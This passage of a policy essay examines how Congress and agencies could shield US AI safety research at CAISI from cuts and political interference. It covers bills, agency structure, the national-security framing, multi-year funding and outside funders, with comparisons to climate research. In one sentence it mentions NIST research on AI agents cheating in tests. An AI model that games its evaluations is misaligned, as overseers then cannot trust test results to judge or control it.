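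A law is therefore most useful when it requires a particular product by a particular date. The AI bills differ on this. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, says CAISI's director "shall" carry out a long list of duties. One is to report to Congress each year, within 90 days of the president's budget request, on new AI capabilities that matter for national security. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, lists activities that the office "may" carry out, and requires NIST to create the office only if Congress provides money. A court would find Lieu's bill much harder to enforce.

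Lieu's bill does more to address interference with research. It would require CAISI to follow scientific integrity rules and let staff report violations anonymously. These measures could help if officials altered a finding, but they wouldn't force officials to publish one.

The main drawback is that a law also sets an office's limits, and sometimes the date when its protection ends. CAISI's legal basis would expire after three years under the Great American draft and after six under Lieu's bill. Supporters would then have to win another vote, perhaps in a more hostile Congress.

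### Several agencies, several budgets

If several agencies fund a subject, opponents have to win several budget fights to end its funding. When the Commerce Department's climate research shrank after FY2010, for example, growth at NASA more than made up for it.

Dividing AI safety research among several agencies works best when the agencies get their money from different appropriations bills. NIST and NSF are both funded by the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, so dividing the research between them offers less protection than it appears to. The Energy and Defense departments have separate bills.

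However, all these agencies answer to the same president. In his FY2026 budget request, Trump proposed cuts to climate research at NASA, NOAA and the Energy Department. Work shared between agencies can also depend on one small office, as USGCRP's did.

For AI, the main drawback would be duplication. Few people know how to test advanced models, and companies would have to deal with several groups of testers. To limit this, the U.S. Senate bill to establish CAISI would have NIST and the Energy Department run a joint testing programme, in coordination with NSF. They would share computers and laboratories, including classified ones, and use existing tools where they could. The programme would end after seven years.

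### Separating research from regulation

There are two reasons to keep AI safety research out of the agency that regulates AI. Companies may refuse to share information with an office that could use it against them, and opponents of regulation have less reason to attack researchers who can't write rules.

There is little evidence from climate research that separating research from regulation protects its funding. NASA and NOAA do not set limits on greenhouse gases, which is the Environmental Protection Agency's job, yet both have faced repeated attempts to cut their climate work. The National Center for Atmospheric Research has even less power over industry, yet the administration has tried to end its climate programmes and close its headquarters, according to *Suit Says 'Animus' Driving Feds' Push To Gut Climate Work* (Lotshaw, 2026). Opponents objected to what the research might justify,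 and housing it in a different organization did not change that.

Separating research from regulation may still help CAISI get access to AI models, which it depends on companies to provide. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised in May 2025 that the office would check models but said "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lieu's bill and the Great American draft would both bar any level of government from using information a company gives CAISI to regulate that company's activities.

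That promise could make it harder to restrict a dangerous model. Suppose a company lets CAISI test a model and the test shows that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Neither text makes clear whether that result counts as information from the company. If it does, officials might be unable to use the government's own best evidence to restrict the model.

The Great American draft also weakens the separation it proposes. CAISI would license the auditors who inspect AI companies, review their findings and refer cases to the attorney general. The companies would probably see such an office as a regulator, even if the law called it something else.

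A newer bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead require companies to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. With the agency handling reviews, CAISI could be free to do research, although its parent, the Commerce Department, would write the regulations.

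### What does the security label leave out?

National security could win AI safety research support from people who dislike regulation, just as weather forecasting shielded some climate research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a recent example, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in October 2026. It would have NIST develop voluntary standards for stopping foreign rivals from copying American models and for using AI to defend power grids and hospitals. This work is useful, but none of it tests whether a model stays under its developer's control.

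CAISI has already been relabelled in this way. When Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the office to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to oppose foreign regulations that burden American companies.

In the autumn of 2026 the office changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump had ordered agencies to make that change in official communications and in documents not governed by statute, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Because the order left out documents governed by statute, a name written into law would have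 been harder to replace.

The word "demonstrable" could do more damage than either name change, because a strict official could use it to reject research on systems nobody has built yet. Lieu's bill avoids this problem by calling for research on risks over several timescales, not only demonstrable ones.

So far the research seems to have narrowed less than the official wording suggests. NIST's page for the office still features work on how AI agents cheat in tests, which matters for keeping them under control. NIST says the office has also issued guidance under its new name on preparing for incidents while companies train and test advanced AI.

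Secrecy has been a clearer drawback. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that CAISI was still not publishing its research in November and that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The guidance on incidents suggests that CAISI still publishes some material, but outside researchers need test results as well as advice. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

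Supporters of the narrower remit also have a good case. CAISI's budget is too small to study every harm from AI, so it makes sense to start with severe dangers that it can measure, especially where the government has secret information that universities lack. Gottheimer similarly says that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network is also easier to defend in Congress than a judgement about which speech is harmful.

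Some outside groups welcomed the 2025 change for related reasons. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the focus on testing and security weaknesses showed that the administration understood innovation and security "must go hand in hand". He wanted Congress to give CAISI more resources and authority. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, praised the emphasis on voluntary testing and asked for adequate funding. Some people told the Associated Press that working closely with the White House could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

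The narrower remit is reasonable for one small testing office if it can publish and someone else pays for the work it drops. NSF is the obvious candidate to fund research on discrimination, public trust and the behaviour of future systems. But the president has asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, so the research CAISI drops may not find another federal funder.

### Money for more than one year

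Congress can make an advance appropriation, in which one year's law provides money that becomes available in a later fiscal year. An agency can also commit the full cost of a three-year grant in the first year, instead of paying one instalment a year and relying on Congress for the rest.

A simplified example shows what difference this makes. An agency plans to spend $20 million a year for five years on three-year research projects, but Congress halves its budget in year three. The example assumes that:

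- The agency gets $20 million in each of the first two years and $10 million in each of the last three.
- All the money goes to projects, and there is no inflation.
- Each project costs $1 million, spread evenly over three years.
- The agency spends its whole budget every year and starts as many projects as it can afford.
- When money runs short, the agency keeps some projects going at full cost and stops the others, which never restart.
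- Nobody takes back money that the agency has already awarded.

With annual instalments, the agency starts 60 projects in year one. In year three it can pay for only 30 of them, so the other 30 stop a year early. It starts another 30 in year four, but the programme ends before their third year.

For example, a funder that pays each grant in full up front might start 20 projects a year for two years, then 10 a year for the next three once its budget is cut. The cut reduces the number of new projects but doesn't affect those already under way.

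| Projects | Annual instalments | Paid in full at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Finished by the end of year five, with no cut | 60 | 60 |
| Finished by the end of year five, with the cut | 30 | 50 |
| Stopped part-way because of the cut | 30 | 0 |
| Still running at the end of year five, with the cut | 30, with no money for their last year | 20, fully paid for |

Paying in full means fewer projects can start early on, which these totals don't show. By the end of year three, 20 fully funded projects have finished, compared with 30 under annual instalments, even after the cut. In a field that changes as fast as AI, that delay could matter more than the final count.

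The result also depends heavily on the assumption that stopped projects never restart. If all 30 could resume in year four, that year's $10 million would pay for their final year, and annual instalments would finish 60 projects. In practice, some teams would wait and others would take jobs elsewhere. If Congress had provided year three's money a year earlier through an advance appropriation, and then left it alone, all 60 original projects would have finished on time.

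Congress can take back money it provided in advance. In July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion of advance appropriations for public broadcasting. Because the president had requested the rescission, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes that most annual spending bills need. Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues, so a similar cut to AI safety research is unlikely to pass before 2029.

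The executive branch is then the greater danger. In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency terminated $20 billion of a $27 billion fund for clean energy lending, and the government rescinded the programme's funding that July, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. The fund made loans rather than paying for research, but it shows that a large multi-year commitment can become a target. Research grants are exposed too, because researchers usually draw the money as they spend it. In the example, 40 fully funded projects would be running at the start of year three with $20 million unspent, and none would finish if the administration cancelled them all.

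The Great American draft would give CAISI multi-year protection. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years, and any money Congress then provided would stay available until CAISI spent it. Because the money would not expire, this would prevent a pocket rescission. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large AI developers, and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation.

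Fees would protect CAISI from annual budget votes better than anything else in the draft. But the office would then depend partly on the companies whose models it tests, and its power to charge them would expire after three years, along with the rest of its legal basis.

Grants paid in full suit university research better than they suit CAISI, which mainly needs to pay its own staff. Congress could use them for a new NSF programme on AI safety, similar to the one NSF ran with Open Philanthropy, without changing how it funds CAISI.

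### Outside funders as a reserve

Private groups have kept some climate work going without federal help. In April 2025, a new alliance hosted by the American Geophysical Union began inviting nominations of American scientists to work on the next IPCC report, a job the government used to coordinate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dismissed federal scientists have also rebuilt the closed climate.gov website at a new address, according to UA.News' *Dismissed US scientists publish climate report*.

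These efforts preserve expertise and information, but they can't replace satellites, long-term measurements, or every official report. NOAA had published a yearly report on the state of the Arctic since 2006 but withdrew from coordinating the 2026 edition, according to The Straits Times' *‘Trying to bury the science’*.

Private status doesn't prevent political pressure either. In August 2026, Trump attacked a chapter on climate science in a manual for judges. The National Academy of Sciences, which is independent of the government, then removed the chapter from its website, saying that questions about how it was written needed an independent review.

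Companies and donors already pay for most AI safety work, so the field has much more funding to fall back on than climate research does. Britain's AI Security Institute could also continue testing if CAISI closed. The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. That ratio is higher than Transformer's, probably because the AP's figure leaves out CAISI's temporary loan.

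Outside funders could keep many researchers employed through a federal cut, but they couldn't guarantee that anyone independent would test the most advanced American models. AI companies can limit what private evaluators see, or stop using them. A British institute has no power to make an American company share a model, and it also has to put British priorities first.
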